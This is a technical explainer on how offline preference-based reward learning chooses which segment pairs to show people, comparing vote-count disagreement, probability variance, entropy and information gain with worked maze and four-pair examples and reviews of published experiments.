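# Choosing Which Comparisons to Ask For: Preference Strength in Offline Reward Learning

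## Learning a reward from comparisons of recorded behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from a reward, a number that scores each step it takes. Somebody has to write the rule that produces this number, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A person can recognise a good attempt, but it is hard to turn that judgement into a formula over the robot's sensor readings. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons instead of a handwritten formula. A person looks at two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, and a program infers a reward from a collection of such answers that would explain them.

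In the offline version, all the behaviour comes from existing recordings, and the system never acts in the world while it learns. The recordings contain far more pairs than anyone could compare, so the method needs a way to choose the few that a person will see.

### Reward, return, value and policy in a small maze

A robot starts on square S, one step west of a junction, J. From J it can reach the goal, G, in two steps by going north through a puddle, P, or in three steps by going south over two dry squares, K and L. The run ends at G. The robot's owner wants it to reach the goal and would prefer it to stay dry. Suppose the reward is 5 for entering G, −2 for entering P, and 0 for every other step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action on each square. It can specify a single action ("at J, go south") or a probability for each action ("at J, go north or south with equal probability").

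The return of a stretch of behaviour is the sum of the rewards along it. From S, the northern route returns 0 − 2 + 5 = 3 and the southern route returns 5. Researchers often discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t (counting from 0) by γ^t, for some γ a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, the two routes return 2.25 and about 3.65. The maze examples below do not use a discount.

The value of a square under a policy is the return that the robot can expect from that square onward if it follows that policy. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write this as V_π(s) = E[Σ γ^h R(s_h, a_h) | s_0 = s] in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Square J has a value of 5 under "go south", 3 under "go north" and 4 under the coin toss.

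The return of a segment, a short stretch of recorded states and actions, can differ from the value of the state where it ends. For example, the segment S→J→K has a return of 0 because none of its steps brings a reward or penalty, but it leaves the robot on K, where the value under the southern policy is 5. It is unclear whether a person comparing two segments judges the steps shown or the state they lead to, and the criteria for choosing questions also differ on this point.

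### From recordings to a policy

The owner never writes down the 5 and the −2. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) describes a procedure for learning a substitute for them, and later work mostly keeps the same general structure.

The procedure starts from a fixed dataset of states and actions with no rewards. The recordings need not show anyone attempting the task. For example, one dataset in Shin and colleagues' experiments holds a million steps of a ball travelling between random points in a maze. A program cuts segments out of the recordings and pairs them at random. It then ranks the pairs by a selection criterion, also called an acquisition function, and asks a person which segment in the top-ranked pair is better. This question is called a comparison query. In many set-ups, the person can also answer "equal". Christiano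 and colleagues also let people say that they could not compare the two segments, and excluded those pairs from the data. The program fits a reward model to all the answers so far, then ranks the pairs again and asks another query. The reward model is usually a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number.

After the last question, the program uses the reward model to label every step in the dataset with a predicted reward. The recordings then have the form of ordinary reinforcement learning data, and an offline algorithm trains a policy on them.

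In the maze experiments, Shin and colleagues began with 5 random pairs and added 10 chosen ones. A script answered each comparison by picking the segment with the higher true return. In the smaller of two mazes, those 15 answers were enough to train a policy that performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward of all million steps, but they were not enough in the larger maze. The team also ran a pilot with six people, all of whom taught the ball to circle an open maze counter-clockwise. No recording contained a full circuit, but offline training can join parts of different recordings into new behaviour.

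Offline algorithms tend to copy the behaviour in the data, so the rewards sometimes hardly matter when that behaviour is already good. When Shin and colleagues gave every step the same average reward, a simulated hopping robot trained on expert recordings scored 617, compared with 572 with the true rewards. In the smaller maze, the same substitution cut the score from 104 to 57. Only tasks like the maze, where the score depends on the rewards, can be used to distinguish a well-chosen set of questions from a poor one.

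### Why nobody can try new behaviour, and why answers are scarce

Ordinary reinforcement learning improves a policy by running it, observing the results and adjusting. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list fields where this is too expensive (robotics, teaching software and healthcare) or endangers people (driving and healthcare). Asking a person to compare two new behaviours raises the same problem, because someone must first run them on a real machine or build a simulator accurate enough to replace it, whereas recorded behaviours only need to be replayed.

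In Christiano and colleagues' online set-up, people kept judging new clips of the policy's behaviour, and the team found that this kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Offline, nobody sees the new policy's behaviour before training ends. The policy may also steer into situations that the recordings barely cover, a problem known as distribution shift, and no new data can correct the estimates there. A mistaken reward therefore does more harm offline, which is one more reason to choose the questions carefully.

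People can answer only a small fraction of the possible questions. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors watched clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds to answer, so a whole experiment used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. A million recorded steps cut into segments of 50 make 20,000 segments and about 200 million pairs. Comparing them all at four seconds each would take one person roughly 25 years without a break. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave each algorithm ten answers per task in the main comparison of *OPRIDE*, their method for choosing offline queries.

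With so few answers, a reward model can fit all of them and still be wrong nearly everywhere else. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) plotted learned rewards against true ones on two simulated walking tasks and found that the learned values bunched towards the middle of the range. Policies that relied on the learned rewards did much worse than policies given the true reward. They avoid this problem by not using a reward model, but most methods for choosing queries still depend on one.

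### From an answer to a reward: the Bradley-Terry model

Fitting a reward to answers takes an assumption about how people answer. Almost everyone in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparisons. Write Δ for the return of the first segment minus the return of the second. Then

P(person prefers the first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

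This is the logistic function of the gap between the two returns, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the probability. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. In the maze, J→P→G returns 3 and S→J→K returns 0, so under the model, the owner prefers the first with probability 0.95.

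The program fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. In practice, it minimises a loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to those answers.

| Gap Δ | Chance of preferring the first | Loss if the person picks the first | Loss if the person picks the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
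| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5.01 |

At a gap of 0.1, the answer is close to a coin toss, and either outcome gives the model about the same loss. At a gap of 5, an answer that contradicts the model's prediction produces a very large loss and forces a large correction.

The numbers in the first column have no natural unit. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated answerer that multiplies the returns by a constant β, which sets how deterministic the answers are. A gap of 1 gives a preference probability of 0.52 when β is 0.1 and 0.993 when β is 5. So a gap is large or small only relative to the noise in the answers, and a criterion that uses the size of gaps depends on the scale the modeller chose.

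The formula also implies that the chance of error approaches zero as the gap grows, but real people still make mistakes when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the probability of choosing the better option at 0.95, however large the gap.

### Several reward models instead of one

Suppose the owner has answered a single query and preferred K→L→G to S→J→P. A reward model that gives the goal +2 and everything else 0 fits this answer, and so does one that gives the puddle −2 and everything else 0. Both predict a gap of 2 and assign the answer a probability of 0.88, so it fits them equally well. For J→P→G against S→J→K, the first model predicts a gap of +2 and the second a gap of −2, so an answer to this query would favour one model over the other.

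To make this a routine, the program trains several reward models, called a reward ensemble, on the same answers and uses their differences to measure what the answers have left open. Identical training would produce identical models, so the training must differ between members. Shin and colleagues start each network from different random weights and found this sufficient with seven members. Christiano and colleagues also give each member its own set of answers, drawn with replacement from the full set, and Yang and colleagues do the same in *OPRIDE*. With ten answers, each member misses about a third of them on average and sees some of the others more than once. The members predict similar rewards for segments that many answers bear on. For other segments, their predictions differ more because of the starting weights and random resampling.

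Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish this uncertainty, which further answers can reduce, from the irreducible randomness of the answers themselves. A pair can have only the second kind. If every member of the ensemble predicts a reward gap near zero, the answer is hard to predict even though the members' predictions agree.

Agreement among the members of an ensemble is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would be, because the members usually share an architecture and a dataset and can all be wrong in the same way.

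### Two kinds of preference strength

For any pair, each member of the ensemble predicts a gap, which is its score for the first option minus its score for the second. The sign of the gap is the member's vote, and the size is its preference strength. The program can compute this strength before asking for a comparison.

A person also finds one option better than the other by some amount. This felt strength may differ from anything the ensemble predicts. For example, a model can predict a gap of 5 between two clips that the person finds about equally good. In some methods, the person reports the strength as a graded answer, but this comes too late to help choose that question.

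An answer such as "the first is better" doesn't show how strong the preference is. Under Bradley-Terry, though, the strength can be estimated from how often the same answer recurs. If the owner judged the same pair 100 times, independently, and chose the first 73 times, inverting the formula would give a reward gap of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Small gaps need many more repetitions, and distinguishing a gap of 0.1 from a tie with reasonable confidence takes about 1,600 answers.

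A budget of ten questions is too small to ask about the same pair 1,600 times. The reward model instead pools answers about different pairs that share states, so each answer slightly improves the estimates of many gaps. This works only to the extent that the person's errors follow the formula. A script that always picks the higher return gives the same answer whether the gap is 0.1 or 5, so repeating the question reveals nothing about the gap's size.

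If a reward model already ranks every pair as the person did, doubling all its rewards still lowers the loss. On a pair with a reward gap of 2, the loss falls from 0.13 to 0.02. Consistent answers therefore don't limit how large the rewards can grow. The training setup does, for example through the penalty on large network weights that Christiano and colleagues used. Part of what looks like preference strength in a model can thus be a product of its training settings, which is a fair reason to ignore the size of the reward gap and count only votes.

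The most common selection criterion scores a pair by p(1−p), where p is the share of ensemble members that favour the first option. Two pairs that split the ensemble evenly therefore get the same score, even if members predict reward gaps of +0.1 and −0.1 on one pair and +5 and −5 on the other. Should the size of the gaps affect which pair the person sees next?

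## Disagreement as a count of votes

Shin and colleagues call the score p(1−p) disagreement, where p is the share of reward models in the ensemble that predict a higher return for the first segment than for the second. A model that predicts equal returns counts as a vote against the first segment, though neural networks rarely produce exact ties.

The formula is the variance of the votes. If a vote for the first segment counts as 1 and a vote for the second counts as 0, the average vote is p. A fraction p of the votes lies 1−p above the average, and the remaining fraction, 1−p, lies p below it. The mean squared distance is therefore p(1−p)² + (1−p)p², which simplifies to p(1−p). It is 0 when the models are unanimous and 0.25 when they split evenly.

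Shin and colleagues' formula for disagreement uses only the models' votes. The program reduces each model's two return estimates to a 1 or a 0 before it takes any variance, which discards the size of the gap between them. However, the paper introduces the criterion as disagreement "among the different return estimates", which sounds like a measure of how far apart the estimated returns lie. The wording and the formula were the same two years earlier in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), which presented a first version of the method at a workshop. Both versions also apply the formula to a single network with dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network so that repeated passes give different predictions. Each pass supplies one vote.

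Shin and colleagues cite Christiano and colleagues for the formula, but the description in the cited paper is less precise. In that paper's method, each reward model predicts which segment the person will prefer, and the program selects the pairs whose predictions vary most across the ensemble. A "prediction" could mean a vote or a probability such as 0.73. Christiano and colleagues called the procedure "a crude approximation". They would rather have ranked queries by the expected value of the information in the answer, but left that to future work.

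### Few scores, many ties

Seven models cannot split evenly, so the highest possible score is 12/49, or 0.245, for a 4–3 split. The other splits score 0.204 (5–2), 0.122 (6–1) and 0 (7–0). The score is the same whichever segment has the majority, so seven models can produce only four different scores. Ensembles of five or fewer models can produce at most three.

| Number of models | Possible scores |
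|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0, 0.222 |
| 5 | 0, 0.16, 0.24 |
| 7 | 0, 0.122, 0.204, 0.245 |
| 100 | 51 different scores from 0 to 0.25 |

Christiano and colleagues used three models in most of their experiments. Their program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people the highest-scoring tenth. If it scored pairs by counting votes, a pair scored 0 when the models agreed and 0.222 when they split 2–1. Whenever more than a tenth of the candidates split the models, those pairs tied, and the score could not determine which of them people saw.

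The candidate pools are often much larger. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared several ways of representing uncertainty about a reward, including an ensemble of five models, and drew queries from a pool of 150,000 pairs per task. Five votes allow only three disagreement scores, so at least 50,000 pairs must share the same score. A hundred models would still leave an average of about 2,900 pairs per possible score.

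Something outside the criterion has to break these ties, such as the order in which the program stored the pairs. Shin and colleagues point out that the search for the next query can stop at any time, because the program draws random pairs and returns the best one it has found when time runs out. With seven models, the first 4–3 pair it finds has the highest possible score, so searching further can't improve the result. If one pair in twenty splits 4–3, finding one takes about twenty draws on average. The criterion filters out pairs on which the models mostly agree, but leaves the choice among the rest to chance.

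That would be harmless if the tied pairs were all equally worth asking about.

### Four pairs and two models

Suppose that an ensemble of two models has to rank four pairs, with the predicted gaps below.

| Pair | Model 1's gap | Model 2's gap | Vote score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.25 |
| B | +5 | −5 | 0.25 |
| C | +10 | +1 | 0 |
| D | +20 | +10 | 0 |

In pair A, both models rate the two segments almost equally but disagree about which is slightly better. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that the person would choose the first segment is 0.525 according to model 1 and 0.475 according to model 2. In pair B, the models disagree strongly, with probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007. Both pairs still get the highest possible score.

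Suppose that one of the two models is right and that the person's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If the person picks the first segment of pair B, that answer is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable under model 1 as under model 2. For pair A, the ratio is e^0.1, or about 1.1. On average, a single answer to B provides as much evidence as roughly a thousand independent answers to questions like A. Even with a budget of only ten answers, a program that counts votes and breaks ties at random would ask A before B half the time.

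C and D both score 0, since the models agree on the winner. But they agree in different ways. On C, model 2 leaves the person a 27% chance of picking the second segment, while model 1 leaves a chance of about 1 in 22,000. On D, both models are practically certain of the answer, although their gaps lie 10 apart, exactly as far as on B. (Criteria based on value differences treat that distance as a reason to ask.)

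A vote depends only on the sign of a gap, so multiplying all the gaps on a pair by the same positive number leaves the pair's score unchanged. The gaps on pair B are 50 times those on pair A, so both pairs get the same score. With a larger ensemble, the score depends roughly on the size of the average gap relative to the spread of the gaps. A pair with an average gap of 0.01 and a spread of 0.1 splits the models about as evenly as one with an average gap of 1 and a spread of 10.

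### Variance of the predicted probabilities

A program can keep some information about the size of each gap by converting the gaps into Bradley-Terry probabilities and taking the variance of those probabilities across the ensemble. With two models, the variance is the square of half the difference between their probabilities. Pair B scores 0.243 and pair A scores 0.0006, so they are no longer tied. Pair C scores 0.018, which ranks it above A even though the models agree on C's winner.

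*B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), describes its disagreement criterion as the variance across an ensemble of preference predictors. It defines a preference predictor by the Bradley-Terry probability, so the criterion is the variance of probabilities. Zhou and Biyik also use the name disagreement, but they take the variance of the predicted label, which is 1 or 0. The name "ensemble disagreement" therefore doesn't show whether the size of the gaps affected the choice of questions.

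Recent work on language models also uses probabilities. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a program draws sixteen responses to each prompt, computes the variance of the choice probability over 100 models for each of the 120 possible pairs, and sends the pair with the highest variance to a simulated person. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) first picks a promising response. In its exploratory mode, it then uses the variance of the estimated win probability to choose a second response to compare with the first. It computes this variance from a statistical approximation of the uncertainty in one reward model, without an ensemble of separately trained networks.

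As gaps grow, every probability approaches 0 or 1, and the variance of the probabilities approaches p(1−p), the variance of the votes. Counting votes therefore treats every model as completely certain of every answer. The models are nearly certain about pair B, where the two scores are 0.243 and 0.25, but they are far from certain about pair A.

However, the score now depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying the gaps on pair A by 10 raises its probability variance from 0.0006 to 0.053, and multiplying them by 100 raises it to almost 0.25. Training settings that inflate a model's rewards therefore influence which pairs the person sees.

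### Entropy: the uncertainty within a prediction

A single reward model has no other votes to disagree with, but its probability still shows how predictable the answer is. The usual measure is entropy. If the model gives the first segment a probability P, the entropy of the answer in bits is

H = −P log₂ P − (1−P) log₂(1−P).

The entropy of a single predictor's preference probability P is 1 bit when P is 0.5 and falls to 0 as P approaches 0 or 1. Lee and colleagues list this entropy alongside ensemble variance as a way to find uncertain pairs. Model 1 gives pair A an entropy of 0.998 bits and pair B only 0.058. Entropy sampling with model 1 would therefore select A, a near-tie, and skip B, because model 1's predictions alone can't show that the models disagree about B.

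There are two ways to compute entropy from an ensemble, and they rank the pairs differently. Kaufmann and colleagues list entropy separately from ensemble variance and describe methods that compute each model's entropy and then average the results. Zhou and Biyik average the models' probabilities first and then compute the entropy of that average.

| Pair | Vote count | Variance of probabilities | Average of the models' entropies | Entropy of the average probability |
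|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.0006 | 0.998 | 1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.243 | 0.058 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.018 | 0.420 | 0.570 |
| D | 0 | below 0.000001 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

Averaging the entropies puts A first, C second and B third, because it favours unpredictable answers whether or not the models disagree. Averaging the probabilities and then taking the entropy ties A and B again, because both averages are 0.5. That average can come from two models that are each unsure or from two that are each sure of opposite answers. Subtracting the average entropy from the entropy of the average probability separates the two cases, and this difference is the information gain.

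### How disagreement compares with random questions

A selection criterion is worth computing only if it beats choosing questions at random. Christiano and colleagues tested this in ablation experiments, which removed one component of their method at a time. One of these replaced the high-variance pairs with random pairs. They used 700 scripted answers per task for simulated robots and 5,500 for Atari games. On some tasks, final performance was worse with the high-variance pairs than with random ones.

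The small ensemble may be one reason. With only three models, the program would have had almost no way to rank the split pairs if it counted votes, and its variance estimates would still have been noisy if it used probabilities. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations from others, such as a tendency to select odd or unrepresentative clips.

Lee and colleagues built B-Pref, a benchmark that replaces people with six scripted teachers, partly to study such choices. One teacher makes no errors, and each of the others has a single quirk, such as giving the wrong answer 10% of the time or putting more weight on the end of a clip. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing questions, including uniform random sampling, with ten runs of each on a simulated four-legged robot. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used disagreement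 sampling for all its experiments because, by its account, the method "reliably resulted in highest performing policies" in B-Pref.

That result supports disagreement more than Christiano and colleagues' result does, but it only weakly supports counting votes. Lee and colleagues define the successful criterion as the variance of probabilities, which gives A and B very different scores. Their system was also online, so the robot kept producing new behaviour for the teacher to compare.

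Zhou and Biyik tested the vote version offline, on 12 datasets of recorded behaviour. They started each method with 8 answers and used it to choose 60 more questions. A script answered with enough noise that roughly 5–15% of its answers were wrong. The researchers then measured how well the learned reward predicted answers to comparisons it had not been trained on.

They tried five ways of representing uncertainty about the reward. The two that predicted best overall were their own method, which tracks a distribution over a compressed set of network parameters, and one that samples many versions of a network's last layer. With either method, questions chosen by disagreement or entropy did no better on average than random ones. Overall, entropy came last of the three criteria, behind information gain and disagreement.

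Zhou and Biyik's own method drew 100 models from its distribution, so having too few possible scores probably doesn't fully explain its poor average result. Its performance also varied considerably across the 12 datasets. Zhou and Biyik attribute the poor average largely to two of them, a large maze and a robot hand twirling a pen, where disagreement did far worse than random questions. On most of the others, it matched or beat the alternatives. Vote counting did better in Shin and colleagues' offline experiments, which compared it with both information gain and random questions.

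### Are there good reasons to ignore size?

When Shin and colleagues define the count, they cite a precedent and don't argue separately for discarding the size of the gaps. Someone might still want to discard it for practical reasons.

The best-known argument for counting votes is that the models' reward scales may not be comparable. Christiano and colleagues describe the scale of a learned reward as arbitrary, and they normalise each model's rewards separately before averaging them. Suppose model 1's rewards came out twice as large as model 2's because of how training went. The two models would rank every pair identically, but model 1's gaps would be twice as large. Pair D could be an example, because halving model 1's rewards makes both gaps +10. Multiplying a model's rewards by a positive number never changes its vote, which gives the count an advantage over criteria that compare sizes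 between models.

The models' scales share a unit, however, because each member of the ensemble fits its answers under the same Bradley-Terry formula. A gap of 1 means a probability of 0.73 in all of them. Training can make one member overconfident, but it doesn't change the unit.

Distinguishing A from B also doesn't require comparing the models. In each model, the gap on B is 50 times as large as the gap on A, and rescaling the model doesn't change this ratio. A program could divide each model's gaps by that model's typical gap over the dataset, and B would still be the larger conflict. (After the division, a gap of 1 would no longer mean a probability of 0.73, so any criterion that uses probabilities would need a new noise setting.) Incomparable scales are thus a reason to be suspicious of D, where only the sizes differ, but they don't justify giving A and B the same score.

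Votes take little computation, which is another possible reason to use them, but they save almost none compared with using the size of the gaps. To find the sign of a gap, the program must first compute the gap, and most of the computation goes into running both segments through every model. Converting the gap to a probability takes one more line of arithmetic. Shin and colleagues note that a program can score candidates in parallel whether it uses votes or information gain. In Zhou and Biyik's main experiments, a run of their method took 12.1 minutes when it chose questions by information gain and 9.9 minutes when it chose them at random. Information gain uses the size of the gaps, yet applying it to a pool of 150,000 pairs added only about two minutes to a run of 60 questions. Computation is a stronger argument against value-based criteria, which also need estimates of what happens after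 a segment ends.

Counting votes also prevents one badly fitted model from dominating the ranking. If six of seven models predict a gap of +0.1 on a pair and the seventh predicts −50, the variance of the raw gaps is about 307. If four models predict +5 on another pair and three predict −5, the variance is 24.5. Ranking by variance would therefore select the first pair because of a single outlier. The vote-based scores are 0.122 for the first pair and 0.245 for the second, so counting votes selects the second.

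But the variance of probabilities does too, at 0.034 and 0.238. A probability stays between 0 and 1 however extreme the gap, so an outlier can't pull the score further than a fully confident vote could. The danger of one model dominating is a good reason to avoid raw gaps, but not a reason to prefer votes to probabilities.

The vote count is also unstable when gaps are close to zero. If retraining moved model 2's gap on pair A from −0.1 to +0.1, the score would drop from 0.25 to 0. The same shift of 0.2 on pair B would not change the score. Small random differences in training therefore affect the score most for near-ties, and a program that always picks the highest-scoring pair will choose some pairs only because such a difference split the vote.

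A better argument for the count applies when answers contain no errors. If the answerer always picks the segment with the higher true return, an answer on A contradicts one of the two models just as surely as an answer on B does. It then makes sense to pick questions that split the models evenly, so that each answer rules out about half of those that remain, regardless of the size of the gaps. Shin and colleagues' script answered this way in their main experiments, as did the error-free teacher in B-Pref.

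Even when a script gives the answers, the training procedure weakens this argument, because the program adjusts the models that an answer contradicts instead of deleting them. It adjusts them under the Bradley-Terry loss. For gaps as small as those on pair A, that loss is almost the same whichever segment is picked, so the answer changes the right model nearly as much as the wrong one. If the answers come from a person who makes Bradley-Terry errors, the argument fails altogether. Even if model 1 is right about A, the person will pick the second segment 47.5% of the time, so a program that ruled out models based on that answer would discard the right one almost as often as the wrong one.

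## Information gain, which registers how sure each model is

A program can keep a model even after an answer contradicts it. It gives each model a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the probability that model had assigned to the answer and then rescaling them so that they add up to 1. A question's information gain is how much the program expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the models.

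### From weights to a formula

Suppose both models in the four-pair example start with a weight of 0.5. The entropy of the weights is then ln 2, or 0.693 nats. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) If the person picks the first segment of pair B, the weights become 0.993 and 0.007, and the entropy falls to 0.040. If the person picks the second segment instead, the models' weights are reversed and the entropy falls by the same amount, so the expected reduction is 0.653 nats.

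Pair C is less obvious, because both models favour the first segment. The person will probably pick it too, which would raise model 1's weight only from 0.5 to 0.58. The other answer has a 13% chance, but model 1 assigns it a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so that answer would reduce model 1's weight to 0.0002. The expected reduction is 0.10 nats, and about nine tenths of it comes from the less likely answer.

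For M equally weighted models, write P_m(y) for the probability that model m assigns to answer y, and P̄(y) for the average of these probabilities. After answer y, the weight of model m is P_m(y) / (M·P̄(y)). Subtracting the expected entropy of the new weights from the entropy of the old ones leaves

I = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_y P_m(y) ln[P_m(y) / P̄(y)].

Splitting the logarithm turns this into a difference of two entropies:

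I = H(P̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(P_m).

The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. Programs use this second form of the formula because it only involves the entropy of a two-way answer, which is easy to compute even when the models have thousands of parameters. Shin and colleagues take it from a 2011 paper by Neil Houlsby and colleagues, who called their method "Bayesian active learning by disagreement".

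| Pair | Predicted gaps | Entropy of the average (nats) | Average entropy (nats) | Information gain (nats) | Vote score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1, −0.1 | 0.6931 | 0.6919 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| B | +5, −5 | 0.693 | 0.040 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| C | +10, +1 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0 |
| D | +20, +10 | 0.00027 | 0.00025 | 0.00002 | 0 |

Information gain breaks the tie between A and B, giving them scores that differ by a factor of about 500. Like the variance of probabilities, it ranks C far above A and gives a score near zero to D, where both models are practically certain of the answer.

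The answer to a comparison can provide at most ln 2 nats, or one bit, of information. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, give this limit as the reason that learning from preferences needs well-chosen questions. Ten answers can identify one reward function among at most 1,024, and only if every question splits the remaining candidates evenly and every answer is certain.

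### Size counts, up to a point

The size of a gap affects the score only through the logistic function, which flattens out as the gap grows. If two models predict gaps of +g and −g, the information gain is roughly g²/8 for small g, so doubling the gaps quadruples the score. For larger g, the score grows more slowly.

| Gaps | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 0.001 |
| ±1 | 0.11 |
| ±2 | 0.33 |
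| ±5 | 0.65 |
| ±10 | 0.69 |

At gaps of ±5, each model already assigns a 99.3% probability to the person choosing the segment it scores higher. At ±10, that probability is 99.995%, so one answer can reveal little more than it could at ±5. The criterion therefore separates a near-tie from a clear conflict but hardly separates a clear conflict from an enormous one. That makes sense if the aim is to find out which model predicts the person's answers, because the person can only pick one segment or the other, but less sense if the size of a reward affects what a policy does later.

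As all the gaps grow, information gain, like the variance of probabilities, comes to depend only on how the models' votes split. Each model's own entropy falls to zero, leaving only the entropy of the vote split. For seven models, that is 0.683 nats for a 4–3 split, 0.598 for 5–2, 0.410 for 6–1 and 0 for 7–0, which ranks the splits in the same order as p(1−p).

Information gain therefore also depends on the scale of the learned rewards. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) limits the scale by defining the reward as a weighted sum of a few given features and limiting the length of the weight vector to 1. Neural networks have no built-in limit of this kind, and if training inflates their rewards, information gain loses its advantage over counting.

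The variance of the predicted probabilities also saturates, but it still differs from information gain. Suppose two models give probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 on one pair, and 0.89 and 0.99 on another. The variance is 0.0025 for both pairs, but the information gain is 0.005 nats for the first and 0.026 nats for the second. On the second pair, the models give the less likely answer probabilities of 11% and 1%, so observing that answer would favour one model over the other by a factor of 11.

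### Questions that a person can answer

Much of the case for information gain in robotics depends on which options people can tell apart. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast to move, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely at first. A program that tries to halve the possibilities might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A reliable answer would rule out half the range, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds.

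Asking about 3 and 7 would divide the range at the same place as asking about 4.9 and 5.1, so the two questions would get identical vote counts. Suppose the person's dislike of a speed grows with the square of its distance from their favourite. Then the reward gap between 3 and 7 is 20 times the gap between 4.9 and 5.1, whatever the favourite is. For someone whose favourite is 4, the gaps are 8 and 0.4, and Bradley-Terry gives a 99.97% chance of a correct answer to the first question and 60% to the second.

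Bıyık and colleagues criticized volume removal, then a popular criterion for choosing comparison queries. Volume removal multiplies the weight of each candidate reward by the probability it assigned to the answer, as Bayes' rule does, but doesn't rescale the weights afterwards. A query's score is the expected loss in total weight. With two options, this is 2P̄(1−P̄), where P̄ is the averaged prediction, and it is largest when P̄ is 0.5.

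But the weights can shrink without the program learning anything. If the program shows the same recording twice, every candidate predicts a 50% chance of either answer, so every weight halves and the relative weights stay the same. Bıyık and colleagues proved that volume removal gives this useless question the highest possible score. They concluded that volume removal had worked in earlier studies only because the search for the best question tended to stop at a local optimum. Information gain gives the same question a score of zero, the lowest possible.

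On the four test pairs, volume removal scores A and B at 0.5, C at 0.23 and D at 0.00005. With two options, it always ranks pairs in the same order as the entropy of the averaged prediction, because both depend only on how close that average is to 0.5. So the entropy criterion that did worst in Zhou and Biyik's comparison ranks pairs the same way as volume removal. Information gain starts from that entropy and subtracts the part that would remain even if the program knew which model was right. Bıyık and colleagues call the two terms the robot's uncertainty and the human's uncertainty, and describe a good question as one where the first is high and the second is low.

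Information gain learned the reward faster than the other criterion in several simulated environments. Users also found its questions easier, both in the simulations and in a study with a Fetch robot arm. However, the program computes the human's uncertainty from the candidate rewards rather than measuring it, so a question counts as easy when the candidates predict a large gap between the options, whether or not the person sees one.

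The criterion's choices also depend on the pool of candidates. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, rank pairs by information gain but first ensure that the candidates vary. Their program plans by refining a set of action sequences over several rounds, and it keeps some sequences from every round. If it kept only those from the last round, people might have to compare nearly identical behaviour, which would make their answers unreliable.

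Because information gain has a unit, a program can also use it to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's score, such as one for the time an answer takes, and stop when the best remaining question scores below zero. Vote counting can't show when to stop, because its top score stays at the maximum as long as any pair splits the models evenly.

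Choosing the best single question each time ignores how questions work together, but the loss is limited because each new answer adds less information the more answers the program already has. Bıyık and colleagues use this property to prove that the one-at-a-time method collects at least 95% as much information as the best possible set of questions if it can ask roughly three times as many. The proof assumes a finite pool of questions and exact scores.

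### Five tasks where the reward matters

Shin and colleagues and Zhou and Biyik both compared information gain with vote counting on recorded data, and they reached opposite verdicts.

Shin and colleagues first checked which tasks could tell a good reward from a bad one. They took 17 standard datasets and trained policies on the true rewards, on rewards of zero everywhere, and on the dataset's average reward everywhere. Their policy learner, advantage-weighted regression, copies the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. With zero rewards, every action gets the same weight, and the method reduces to plain imitation. They then measured how much of the true reward's advantage disappeared:

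degradation = (true − best trivial) / (true − worst trivial).

Here "true" is the score with the true rewards, and the trivial scores are those of the two constant rewards and a random policy. If any trivial score was at least as high as the true score, the degradation was zero. They kept the five tasks with a degradation of about 20% or more.

The two mazes passed easily, at 87% and 86%, and a traffic-merging task reached 58%. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot recorded under random control, was right at the threshold, with 20.0%. A kitchen task for a robot arm reached 25%, but its published scores have only one decimal place, and at that precision the all-zero reward does as well as the true one (0.3 in both cases).

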